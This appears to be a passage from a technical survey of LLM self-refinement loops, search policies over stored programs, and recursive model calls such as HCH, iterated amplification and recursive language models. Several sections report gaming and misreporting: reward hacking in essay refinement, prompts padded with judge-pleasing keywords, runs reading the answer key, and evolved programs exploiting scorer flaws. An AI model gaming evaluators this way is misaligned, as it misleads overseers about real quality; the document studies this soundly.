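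Automatic tests can be wrong too, especially if a model wrote them. *ExeCRE* (2026) found that unreliable tests triggered corrections to code that already worked. One existing method stayed below its starting accuracy throughout. ExeCRE discards tests from sources it rates as unreliable, and its accuracy didn't drop in the early rounds.

Another model's work is also outside information, but it isn't a reliable check. Reitich gave Llama 3.2 worked solutions written by Mistral, a weaker model on these arithmetic problems, and Llama's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When the roles were reversed, Mistral's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. In a separate test, Llama revised 357 of its own working programs and broke 28. When material written by Mistral was added to the prompt, Llama broke 100.

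### When models can't use correct feedback

A loop can fail even if its feedback is complete and correct. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models writing tasks that software can check exactly, such as reaching a precise word count while keeping certain phrases. After each draft, the software listed every remaining violation. The models could revise up to eight times.

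Average success across three kinds of task ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B, a very small model, to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 99.0%, so the best current models can do these tasks almost perfectly. Among smaller models, size did not reliably predict success: Llama 3.1 8B reached 75.8%, while Qwen3 32B reached only 56.0%. Llama also led three other small models by at least 42 points when they all revised the same drafts, so its advantage didn't come from better first drafts.

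Jiang and colleagues tested how models respond to feedback by keeping a draft fixed and varying the number of words that the software asked the models to add or remove. Qwen3 32B could remove too many words and add too few. Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the word count unchanged when asked for anything from removing 10 words to adding 20. The size of the response affects whether a loop reaches its target. If the target is 100 words and a model always makes twice the requested change, a draft of 110 words becomes 90, then 110 again, and never reaches 100.

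Between 79% and 90% of failed runs, depending on the kind of task, produced an exact copy of an earlier draft, and between 49% and 71% ended with three identical drafts in a row. Runs that had repeated themselves more by the fourth revision were much less likely to succeed later, even after the researchers adjusted for how far each draft was from its target.

The context-update rule affects this repetition. When a run had started repeating, Jiang and colleagues deleted the earlier drafts and feedback but kept the current ones. On the word-count task, this raised the chance of escaping the repetition at the next step by 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 for GLM-4 9B, but final success rose by only 11 and 5 points, respectively. On other tasks, deleting the history sometimes made repetition worse. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* found no overall benefit from keeping the full history,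 and on a set of competition programming problems, keeping it lowered recovery by 7.5 points.

Models can also fail to fully use feedback about facts and reasoning. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), their accuracy levelled off below what it should have reached, even when the feedback came from a model that had the right answers. The researchers ruled out several explanations, including the models' confidence and familiarity with the data, but didn't find the cause.

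### Scores that rise while quality doesn't

An essay has no answer key, so a loop that improves essays has to rely on an evaluator's opinion. *Reward hacking* means raising the evaluator's score without improving the quality it is supposed to measure. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) is an early demonstration of this in a loop that does no training.

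One experiment started with 23 college application essays written by people. For five rounds, one copy of a model gave feedback and scores from 1 to 10, and another copy rewrote the essay. Three people then graded each version using the same rubric, and nobody graded two versions from the same run.

With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. The judge's and human scores agreed closely only on grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were still too high, but the gap was smaller and the human scores rose in the later rounds. Pan and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be less prone to reward hacking, though comparing two models can't separate the effect of size from that of their other differences.

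The researchers also varied how many earlier rounds each copy could see. GPT-3.5's scores diverged from the human scores when both copies saw one earlier round, and more so when both saw three. When one copy saw one round and the other saw three, the gap was not statistically significant. Whether the copies shared the same context therefore seemed to matter more than how long the context was.

Pan and colleagues think the two copies miss the same flaws, so the edits drift towards text that both overrate. One of their own results counts against this. Another copy of the judge, given each essay without the preceding dialogue, produced scores close to the human ones. If the essays themselves had caused the high scores, this copy should have overrated them too. The dialogue may instead have inflated the scores, perhaps because it showed that the author had followed the judge's advice. But that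 doesn't explain why the gap shrank when the judge was given more history than the author. With only 23 essays in each condition, some of these differences could be noise.

Repetition alone can also raise a pass rate. Suppose an evaluator accepts 10% of wrong answers, and a model keeps attempting a question it can't solve until an answer passes. Within ten independent attempts, there is about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) that the evaluator accepts a wrong answer.

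Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a model against its own judgements on maths problems, where true accuracy is known. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at 20%. Zhou found the same pattern without training when a judge picked the best of several answers. A strict panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of the manufactured errors, which suggests that different models can share blind spots.

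Evaluators can also look more reliable than they are. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) examined loops that rewrite an agent's prompt to raise its score. In one loop, the rewritten prompt raised the score by wrapping every explanation in boilerplate full of keywords that the judge scored highly, without adding any substance. The developers had tuned the judge on 15 code directories until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but it agreed only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories. Exact scoring didn't prevent cheating when the answer key was accessible. Across six sets of tests, runs that read the key reported scores of 100%, compared with 35.3% to 88.9% for clean runs.

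## Search policies: choosing which earlier output to build on

A loop that always revises its latest answer can replace a good answer with a worse one and never recover it. If the software stores every output with its score, the next round can start from any of them, and the rule for choosing which one is called the *search policy*. Researchers have built elaborate policies, some adapted from game-playing programs and some from evolutionary computing. In most controlled tests so far, these have done little better than much simpler rules on the same budget, although some of the best-known discoveries came from systems that use them.

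### One notation for many searches

The notation that Juneja and colleagues use for their tree of experiments fits most of these systems. After t rounds the tree is G(t), with scored candidates as nodes and edits as edges. The next round is an action

a(t) = (p(t), h(t), c(t))

where p(t) is the parent, h(t) is the idea to test, and c(t) is the new code, which starts from the parent's code. The search policy picks the parent, and the operator then turns that parent into a child.

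Here is a made-up search after three rounds, where v0 is the starting program:

| Node | Parent | Score |
|---|---|---|
| v0 | – | 50 |
| v1 | v0 | 60 |
| v2 | v0 | 55 |
| v3 | v1 | 58 |

Five common policies would continue it in different ways:

| Policy | Next parent |
|---|---|
| Independent sampling | v0, as in every round |
| Refinement chain | v3, the latest |
| Greedy tree search | v1, the best |
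| Monte Carlo tree search | v1, then perhaps v2 |
| Evolution with an archive | A random draw that favours v1 |

Independent sampling, also called best-of-N, starts each attempt from v0 or from the task description alone, and submits the best one. A refinement chain builds on the latest program even when an earlier one scored higher, although many versions also show the model the best program so far. Greedy tree search builds on the best program so far. AIDE, a widely copied agent for machine-learning tasks, does this but also spends some rounds repairing programs that crashed.

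*Monte Carlo tree search* gives a bonus to branches that it has neglected. The usual formula, UCT, gives each child the value

average reward in its branch + c × √(ln N / n)

where n is the number of visits to the child, N is the number of visits to its parent, and c sets the size of the bonus. Rescale the scores so that v0 has 0 and v1 has 1. The branch under v1 then averages 0.9 over two visits, and v2 has 0.5 from one. With c = 1, their values are 1.64 and 1.55, so the search goes to v1. If the new child of v1 scores another 58, the values become 1.55 and 1.68, and the search switches to v2.

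*MARS* (Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for an agent that writes machine-learning programs. The search can keep editing a working program until that program has a set number of children. When the best score stops improving, the search also returns to the root and drafts a program from scratch. The reward is the rescaled score multiplied by (t/L)^w, where t is the program's running time and L is the time limit. With w = −0.1, a program with a rescaled score of 0.8 gets a reward of 0.92 if it uses a quarter of the time limit and 0.80 if it uses all of it.

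*Evolution with an archive* draws the parent at random from a stored population. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, describe a Meta agent that ranks its N candidates by score, with rank 1 for the best, and gives the candidate of rank r a weight of

(N − r + 1)^(1/T)

Dividing each weight by the total gives the probabilities. T is a temperature, and it works much as it does when a model picks a token. For v1, v3 and v2, which rank first, second and third:

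| Temperature | v1 | v3 | v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/6 | 2/6 | 1/6 |
| 0.5 | 9/14 | 4/14 | 1/14 |
| 0.2 | 243/276 | 32/276 | 1/276 |

AIRA2 uses a temperature of 0.2, which is almost greedy with three candidates. With 100 candidates, however, the best one gets only about 6% of the draws, and the top ten together get about 47%. The probabilities depend on rank and not on the size of a lead, so they would be the same if the three scores were 60, 59.9 and 1.

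Archives often protect variety as well. FunSearch does this with islands. Another method, MAP-Elites, sorts programs into boxes by their traits and keeps the best program in each box. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives length and complexity as examples of these traits. When programs are sorted by length, a mediocre long program can survive if no better long program exists. AIRA2 combines two parents in 15% of its rounds, which makes the record of its search a graph instead of a tree.

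### Why textbook search doesn't carry over

A textbook search algorithm needs to expand a node only once, because the expansion lists all its successors. When a language model writes the successors, a second expansion gives different ones. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) re-ran saved prompts ten times each. They had to report separately how often the new program parsed, how often it ran and how well it then scored, because the outcomes didn't cluster around one average. A bad child is therefore weak evidence against its parent, and any limit on the number of children is a guess about when to give up. The path sums used to measure reachability have the same problem, since they need a fixed set of arrows.

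Textbook algorithms also check each new state against a table of states already visited. Exact matching misses programs that do the same thing with different text, as it missed equivalent formulas in Song's graph. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found a run whose top 69 programs all had different text but cheated the scorer in the same way. Partial repetition is common too. Pelleriti and colleagues found that, across 121 runs of four archive-based systems, about 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier in the search.

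Some loops can't return to an earlier output. Li classifies tasks by whether an agent can undo an action, and lists written reasoning and code generation as reversible, dialogue as irreversible, and web navigation as "maybe". Returning is easy when the outputs are stored programs, because the software can always reload one.

The scores are also less reliable than those in textbook search problems. Juneja and colleagues point out that a program's score depends on both the quality of the idea and the quality of the code. An untuned Transformer, the type of network behind language models, can score below a well-tuned older design, and a policy that chooses by score will then keep improving the older design. Their agent, ARTS, instead has a reasoning model read the logs of earlier experiments and choose the parent. ARTS beat the leading methods on 16 of 22 machine-learning tasks. But it also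 uses separate models for ideas and code, keeps notes, and samples its ideas from a deliberately varied list, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from choosing better parents.

### Searches with equal numbers of tokens

Comparing policies by the number of programs generated is unfair because an archive-based system typically puts several old programs into every prompt, and the model uses extra compute to read them.

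Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, gave every search 600,000 tokens per problem, which cost about four dollars with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They used 40 problems from AtCoder's heuristic programming contests, such as planning a patrol route for a camera car, which have no known exact solution. The searches could see results on five public test cases, and hidden cases determined the final scores. These are the averages over three runs:

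| Search | Starting point | Programs tested per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent refinement | Short chains, each from the problem statement | 54 | 1560 |
| FlashEvolve | Short chains, mostly from the best program so far | 41 | 1542 |
| Sequential refinement | One long chain | 36 | 1458 |
| AIDE | Greedy tree search | 47 | 1429 |
| Best-of-N | The problem statement every time | 96 | 1426 |
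| ShinkaEvolve port | Draws from an archive | 27 | 1402 |

The port is the team's own adaptation of ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system in the style of AlphaEvolve. Independent refinement beat best-of-N by 133 points and the port by 158, and both differences were statistically significant. FlashEvolve, which the team designed, beat best-of-N by 116 points and the port by 140. Best-of-N tested by far the most programs but never revised any.

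Each of the port's programs took about 26,000 tokens, and archived programs shown for inspiration filled 46% of a typical prompt. This high token use explains only part of the gap with FlashEvolve, because the port also gained less from each program it tested. In another batch, the team doubled the port's budget. The port then tested more programs than FlashEvolve had on the original budget, but still scored 108 points lower.

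The most direct test of parent choice compared chains that start from the best program with chains that start from the problem statement. Starting from the best program scored 41 points higher over five runs, but the experiment could only detect differences of about 47 or more, so a modest benefit remains possible. On one problem, FlashEvolve scored zero in 9 of 18 runs because the first program it saved as "best" passed no public cases. Other programs that passed none tied with it and did not replace it, so every chain meant to start from a successful program started from that one.

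In a later batch, OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, scored 207 points below independent refinement. A version of Monte Carlo tree search was only 41 points behind independent refinement under the team's own scoring and 1 point behind under the official rules. But it hardly built a tree, since about 40% of its programs were fresh drafts and the average depth was 0.8 edits.

The evidence that refinement beats plain sampling is weaker than the evidence that it beats the port. FlashEvolve led best-of-N by 260 points on ten problems that the team had used during development and by 67 on the other 30, so more than half of its overall lead came from those ten. On ten contests held after the model's training cutoff, best-of-N scored 75.2%, independent refinement 73.2% and the port 62.1%. With Gemini 3 Flash, all five searches tested scored within 42 points of one another.

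Oved and colleagues reached a similar result by re-examining 600 finished runs of three archive-based systems, OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve. Each proposal from these systems used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for an independent sample. Earlier studies that allowed both methods the same number of proposals had therefore let the evolutionary systems use roughly six times as many tokens.

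At equal token cost, and after the team removed programs that cheated, evolution beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 11 of 15 combinations of system and task, and was slightly behind in one. In the other three, evolution won by 23–28%. All three were on the Heilbronn problem, which is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. On that problem, editing a good arrangement kept improving the result.

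The team could compare the two methods only up to the budget where its independent samples ran out, which covered about a fifth of the evolution data. At that point, sampling had almost levelled off on most tasks, while evolution was still improving. Evolution would probably have compared better at a larger budget.

### Greedy search against broader search

Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *FML-bench*, held more of the surrounding software constant. They gave six research agents the same model, GPT-5.4, the same code editor and 100 experiments per task. The agents differed in how they came up with ideas, what they remembered and which result they built on. Each agent worked three times on each of 18 machine-learning research tasks. A score of 1 would mean an improvement equal to the whole distance between the worst and best possible results:

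| Agent | Policy | Mean improvement |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | Tree search in four stages, with a written journal | 0.193 |
| Autoresearch | Greedy: keep a change only if the score rises | 0.192 |
| AIDE | Greedy tree search with repairs | 0.178 |
| OpenEvolve | Archive with islands | 0.151 |
| The AI Scientist v1 | Parallel chains | 0.132 |
| AIRA | Monte Carlo tree search | 0.132 |

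The simplest agent tied with the most complex one. The gaps lower in the ranking are less reliable than they look, because a few tasks with large scores dominate the averages. Without one privacy task and one continual-learning task, OpenEvolve and Autoresearch would both average about 0.157.

Zou and colleagues think that the best policy depends on how common improvements are. If 30% of small changes help, a greedy search finds one every three or four experiments, so there is no reason to look elsewhere. If 1% help, it has a 37% chance of finding none in 100 experiments. Greedy search also can't accept a temporary drop in score. If improving a program from 60 to 80 requires an intermediate version that scores 55, Autoresearch will discard that version.

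Their results fit this account. Autoresearch ranked first on tasks where improvements were common and sixth where they were rare. They then built an agent that starts greedily and branches out from several good candidates once progress stops, and it averaged 0.208. This is encouraging, but they divided the tasks into the two groups after seeing the results, and they tested the new agent on the same 18 tasks whose results had led them to design it.

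Diversity alone didn't seem to help. An agent's final result had almost no correlation with the number of distinct families of solutions it tried (0.01) and a weak positive correlation with how far it moved from the starting code (0.12).

Better evidence for building on stored results comes from AIRA2. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran it on 30 competitions from Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, using eight graphics processors at once. They compared the full system with a version in which every attempt started from nothing:

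| | Percentile after 24 hours | Percentile after 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution, eight processors | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Fresh attempts only, eight processors | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| Evolution, one processor | 56.8 | 63.5 |

The fresh attempts soon stopped improving, and after three days a single processor that reused earlier work had nearly caught up with eight that didn't. Like the contest results of Xu and colleagues, this experiment favours revising over starting again. It doesn't show that drawing parents by rank is better than taking the best one, because it didn't include a greedy version.

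An earlier study by Toledo and colleagues made that kind of comparison. According to *ScienceFlow* (2026), it found that Monte Carlo tree search and evolution added only marginal benefits when they used AIDE's operators, which suggested that the operators were the bottleneck. The AIRA2 team, which includes Toledo, now considers that finding confounded by noisy scores. They also tested the operator directly. Replacing AIRA2's multi-step coding agent with single model calls lowered performance by 5.5 percentile points at 3 hours but only 2.3 at 72, so with enough time the search made up for most of the simpler operator's weakness.

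### Choosing the highest of many noisy scores

Suppose 100 programs all have a true score of 50, and each measurement adds random noise with a standard deviation of 5. The highest measured score will then be about 62.5 on average. Averaging ten measurements per program would bring it down to about 54. In a search, this error also affects later programs, because the program with the highest measured score becomes a parent.

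In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) had models design *scaffolds*, the prompts and control flow around a model, for answering competition maths questions. The searches chose winners by their average accuracy over three evaluations. When the team evaluated the winners ten times, they found that the accuracies from the search stage had all been too high. ShinkaEvolve was no better than independent sampling, and both did worse than asking the model several times and taking the majority answer, a scaffold that a person could write in minutes.

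AIRA2 had the same problem when its agents scored their own work on data splits they chose. These agents reached the 56.8th percentile after 24 hours and slipped to 56.3 after 72. With one fixed split whose answers they couldn't see, agents reached 71.8 after 24 hours and 76.0 after 72. Lucky splits and bugs explain the decline better than overfitting, which earlier researchers had blamed for such declines. Overfitting means that a program fits the peculiarities of the data used to choose it. If it were the main cause, choosing the final program on fresh data should have helped a lot, but it made almost no difference. One kind of bug gave a program a perfect score whatever it did, which ruined the rest of the search.

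Even with an exact scorer, chance can decide which policy looks best. Suppose policy X always reaches 60, while policy Y reaches 80 in one run out of ten and 50 in the others. Y averages 53 in a single run, which is worse than X. If we run each policy 40 times and keep the best result, Y averages almost 80, which is better than X.

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, observed this kind of reversal. They ran three archive-based systems on five tasks, with 40 runs of 200 rounds for each combination. On Cloudcast, where a program plans cheap data transfers between cloud regions and the scorer is deterministic, the order changed completely:

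| System | Average of one run | Best of 40 runs |
|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 (first) | 1.59 (second) |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 (second) | 1.52 (third) |
| EvoX | 1.19 (third) | 1.82 (first) |

Most papers report between one and three runs. A user who can do only one run should choose a different system from a user who can do 40. The best run length also varied between systems. On a task about scheduling requests to language models, with a tenth of the full budget, OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22 rounds each, and EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 rounds each.

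More runs also mean more chances to find a flaw in the scorer. On a task about scheduling database transactions, AdaEvolve's best program scored 21,277, more than four times any earlier result, but it scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions. The validity check rejected schedules that repeated a transaction but not schedules that left some out. Two of the 40 runs exploited this flaw, so a study with three runs would have had about a 15% chance of revealing it. When the team required complete schedules in its token comparison, AdaEvolve's advantage over independent sampling on this task fell from a factor of 5.06 to 1.02.

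Public test cases can mislead a search even without any cheating. Pelleriti and colleagues took the programs that scored best on the public cases of AtCoder problems and tested them on the private cases. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score rose while its private rating fell by 1,610 points, whereas OpenEvolve's private rating rose by 1,606.

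### Discoveries made with archives

These comparisons seem at odds with the results of archive-based search. FunSearch used an archive to find its record set of 512 points, and AlphaEvolve used one to find its scheduling rule for Google's computers. Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve 67 mathematical problems, and it matched the best known result on most of them and improved on several. One was the finite-field Kakeya problem, which asks for a small set that contains a line in every direction, in a space with finitely many points. AlphaEvolve wrote a general construction, Google's Deep Think proved that it works, and Google's AlphaProof wrote the proof in Lean, a proof checker. A construction for a related problem led to a new paper by Terence Tao, one of the four researchers.

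Gideoni and colleagues tried nine of AlphaEvolve's original problems with a budget of $20 each. They compared ShinkaEvolve with independent sampling and with a second simple method, which shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully and ignores their scores. Four of the problems show the range of results:

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Random earlier programs |
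|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Heilbronn triangles (higher is better) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

The method that showed the model randomly chosen earlier programs matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems and AlphaEvolve on four. On Heilbronn, showing the model earlier programs clearly helped, and the method matched AlphaEvolve's result without favoring the better ones. The team could run ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so some of these differences may be luck.

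None of the cheap searches, however, came anywhere near AlphaEvolve's 593 for the kissing number, which is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one. AlphaEvolve's budget for these problems is unknown but was probably much larger, and its prompts contained more mathematical knowledge, so the gap can't be attributed to the archive alone. Still, a tie at $20 on some problems is weak evidence of a tie on harder ones.

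Small percentage differences can also matter a great deal. The four circle-packing results differ by about 0.15%. In the token comparison by Oved and colleagues, two of the archive-based systems beat independent sampling on circle packing by 4%, which counts among the wins of "5% or less" but would be decisive for a mathematician trying to set a record.

AlphaEvolve usually works on mathematics in what Georgiev and colleagues call search mode, which also doesn't fit neatly into a tree of programs. Each program gets a fixed time, perhaps 100 seconds, to search for an improvement on the best mathematical object found so far. A program's score therefore depends on when it runs, since a program that quickly improves a poor object may do nothing for a good one. Several programs in succession can contribute to the final object, and they can be on different branches of the tree. None of the comparisons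 by Xu, Zou or Oved and their colleagues isolates this arrangement.

It is also unclear how much of a large archive a search uses. Pelleriti and colleagues found that, in searches of 100 rounds, the winning program was a median of six edits from its starting point for mathematical problems and four for contest problems. Most stored programs contributed no code to the winner. They may still have contributed ideas, because these systems also show programs other than the parent to the model.

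People do a lot of the work before the search starts. Gideoni and colleagues rewrote one of the nine problems, an uncertainty inequality, so that it covered a wider class of functions. Every method improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521 under the old formulation and to 0.3482 under the new one, a gain about 20 times as large. Expert advice in the prompt also mattered. ShinkaEvolve reached its published circle-packing result in all three runs with the advice and in one of three without it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which goals and constraints would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

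A poor result for one archive-based system doesn't show that all of them perform poorly. The open-source system in *CodeEvolve* (2025), which uses islands, beat both OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems at equal budgets. Xu and colleagues tested their own ports of those two systems, and the ShinkaEvolve port was still improving when they gave it twice as many tokens. To find out what the archive adds to a discovery, someone would have to keep AlphaEvolve's problem statements, prompts, models and full budget, and change only the rule that picks the parent.

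## Models that call copies of themselves on parts of a problem

An agent can split a problem into parts, give them to copies of itself, and take their answers as input, whereas every round of an archive-based search works on the whole problem. The copies can split their parts again, so the history is a tree of calls. Each node in this tree answers a different question, while the nodes in a search policy's tree are alternative answers to the same question.

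### One question, thirteen calls

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) uses the example of a city choosing between two designs for its public transport. It splits the choice into three questions: how useful the designs are, what they cost and what could go wrong. The cost question can be split again, for example into construction, maintenance and non-financial costs. If the model calls a copy of itself on each of the three questions, and each copy calls three more, the answer takes 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 calls.

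When the calls run one at a time, the state is a stack of unfinished texts. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, define two moves on it. A *call* pauses the current text and puts a new one on top that contains only the subquestion. A *return* deletes the top text and adds its answer to the one below. Here is one branch of the example:

| Step | Bottom of the stack | Middle | Top |
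|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which design is better? | – | – |
| 2 | Which design is better? | Which costs less? | – |
| 3 | Which design is better? | Which costs less? | Which costs less to build? |
| 4 | Which design is better? | Which costs less? Building: A | – |
| 5 | Which design is better? Cost: A | – | – |

Seen this way, the run is again a single path from one stack to the next. But the model reads only the most recent text, so no call receives the whole state.

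An ordinary agent loop is the special case where the tree has one branch. *Harness as a Language* (2026) explains that each step of such a loop could pass the whole history to one new copy of the model and return that copy's answer unchanged, which programmers call *tail recursion*.

### A person who can consult copies of the same arrangement

The best-known recursive definition of this kind is HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first posted in 2016), Paul Christiano imagines a person with a machine that answers questions exactly as that person would if they had the machine. Christiano offered HCH as a precise way to specify a person's "enlightened judgment", roughly what they would conclude with a great deal of help in thinking.

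With a limit on depth, the definition is straightforward:

HCH₀(Q) = the person's answer to Q without help

HCHₙ(Q) = the person's answer to Q when they can put questions to HCHₙ₋₁

If everyone asks three questions, HCH₂ is the 13-call tree and HCH₁₀ needs 88,573 people.

Without a limit on depth, HCH is defined in terms of itself. Any set of answers that satisfies the definition is a fixed point, and a commenter on the post, cousin_it, objected that there are probably many, some of them weird. For example, if the person passes every question on unchanged and repeats whatever answer comes back, every possible set of answers satisfies the definition. One remedy is to require each subquestion to be simpler than its parent, with the simplest ones answered unaided, so that every branch ends even without a fixed limit on depth.

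### Iterated amplification

Nobody can hire 88,573 copies of a person, so Christiano and others proposed training a model to stand in for the helpers. *Iterated amplification* works like this:

1. A person, H, receives a question and puts several subquestions to the current model, X.
2. H combines the replies into an answer. H and the copies of X together are called Amplify(H, X).
3. Training teaches X to give that answer directly, without the subquestions.
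4. The process repeats with the improved X.

A critical post, *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, writes this process as A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n])), where "distil" means training a faster model to do the same job. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls it *imitative amplification* when the model is trained by imitation. The weights change between rounds, whereas they stay fixed when a model is only being used.

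X starts out answering at random, so in the first round it learns to imitate H working alone. In the second round, it learns to imitate H helped by copies of X from the first round. If the imitation were perfect, each round would add one level to the tree, and A[n+1] would match HCHₙ. No round runs a deep tree, because X has already learned to imitate the lower levels.

Christiano and colleagues tested this on five toy tasks. In one, a permutation sends each of 64 items to another item, and the question is which item you reach from a given start after up to 63 steps. For 12 steps, H asks which item comes six steps after the start, then which item comes six steps after that one. H can't ask the two questions in parallel because the second depends on the answer to the first. The other tasks were to evaluate a variable defined in terms of others, add up a function's values over a pattern, find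 the shortest route through a network, and find which labelled group a point belongs to.

X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. Amplification needed 6,000 to 24,000 queries to H, compared with tens of millions of correct examples for ordinary training, although it took about twice as much computation per question. But H was a short program written for each task, and the researchers say the experiments don't show whether people can split interesting real tasks into parts.

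When accuracy was measured at different depths, Amplify(H, X) was slightly less accurate at each level than X was at the level below, because H needs several correct answers from X to produce one of its own.

### How errors grow in a tree

Suppose each call in the 13-call tree has a 2% chance of error, independent of the others, and any error makes the final answer wrong. The final answer is then right with probability 0.98¹³, or 77%. Adding a fourth level brings the total to 40 calls and lowers this probability to 45%, and adding a fifth brings it to 121 calls and 9%.

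Checking and redundancy can both prevent much of this. If a check catches 80% of wrong answers and never rejects a right one, and the software redoes every rejected call, the error rate per call falls to about 0.4%. Alternatively, three copies could answer each question and vote. The vote fails only if at least two of them err, which happens about 0.12% of the time.

Both calculations assume that copies fail independently. Copies of one model share its blind spots, however, so suppose that half of the errors are on questions that every copy gets wrong in the same way, including the copy that does the checking:

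| Chance that the 13-call tree is right | Independent errors | Half the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 77% | 77% |
| Check each answer and redo rejected ones | 95% | 85% |
| Three copies vote on each answer | 98% | 87% |

More copies would hardly help in the right-hand column, because even a perfect vote would leave a 1% error rate per call, which limits the tree's success rate to 88%.

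Where the vote takes place also matters. Running the whole tree three times and voting only on the final answer takes 39 calls, the same as voting at every node. But even with independent errors, this raises the chance of success only to 86%, because each tree has 13 chances to go wrong before the vote.

Correlation between errors on *different* questions has the opposite effect. If one misreading makes all 13 calls wrong in 2% of runs and the other runs have no errors, the tree is right 98% of the time.

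The "any error" rule is harsh for some tasks, such as counting, where one mislabelled line changes the total by only one. A subtask that the model has just invented also has no answer key, so it isn't obvious how to check it. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) describes a method in which the parent writes weighted success criteria before the child starts, so the criteria can't be adjusted afterwards to fit the child's work. However, the parent and child share the same model weights, so the parent's criteria may omit the very thing the child gets wrong.

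### Recursive language models

The most widely studied current system uses recursion to read texts that are too long for a model's input. In a *recursive language model*, or RLM, which Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, introduced, the software stores the long text as a variable in a Python session. The model at the root sees only basic facts about the text, such as its length and first few words. Each round then goes as follows:

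1. The model writes code, for example to search for a keyword or cut the text into pieces.
2. The session runs the code, which can call a model on any piece and save the reply in a variable.
3. The root model sees a shortened version of whatever the code printed.
4. The loop ends when the code sets a variable named "Final".

Because the calls are part of the code, a short program can loop over a thousand passages and call a model on each. An agent that had to write out every request would run out of space.

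At depth 0, the root can run code but can't call a model. At depth 1 it can call an ordinary model, and at depth 2 or more the helpers are themselves RLMs. The team used GPT-5 at the root and the cheaper GPT-5-mini for the helpers:

| | Search in 1,000 documents | Label and count lines | Find matching pairs of lines | Average cost per question on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 0.0 (too long) | 44.0 | 0.1 | $0.16 |
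| RLM, depth 0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 | $0.69 |
| RLM, depth 1 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 | $0.33 |
| RLM, depth 2 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 | $0.33 |
| RLM, depth 3 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 | $0.39 |

For document search, nearly all the gain came from keeping the text outside the model. On OOLONG, a labelling benchmark that depends on almost every line, doing only this made results worse, and the gain came from calls to helpers. Deeper recursion clearly helped only on the pairs test, which has just 20 questions.

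With Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model, the labelling score fell from 48.0 at depth 1 to 26.0 at depth 2. The team blames syntax errors, since this model often writes faulty code and the helpers also write code at depth 2.

Average costs were similar to those of other agents, but some runs were far more expensive. Labelling at depth 2 cost $1.10 on average, with a standard deviation of $3.25. Stopping the model from writing its own control flow can prevent runaway calls. *The Y-Combinator for LLMs* (2026) replaces free-form code with a few fixed operations, such as split, map and reduce, so the maximum number of calls is known before the run starts. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a looser safeguard, which limits recursion to a depth of three by default.

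### Does the recursion itself help?

Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple doubt that recursion is the main reason RLMs work. In *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026), they reran the GPT-5 system with and without helpers. It scored higher without them on document search (89.7 against 86.0) and on questions about code (65.2 against 59.5), but lower on labelling (50.5 against 53.0). Zhang, Kraska and Khattab had found that helpers raised scores by 3 to 4 points on search and code, and by 20 points on labelling. The tests had only 50 to 150 questions each, so the smaller differences in both studies could easily be due to chance.

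Repeated runs made a bigger difference. Alizadeh and colleagues ran the system eight times per question, took the most common answer, and used the model's stated confidence and the length of its reasoning to choose among the runs that agreed. This raised the labelling score with helpers from 53.0 to 65.5. They describe the time budget as equal because the eight runs happen in parallel, but eight runs use far more computation than one.

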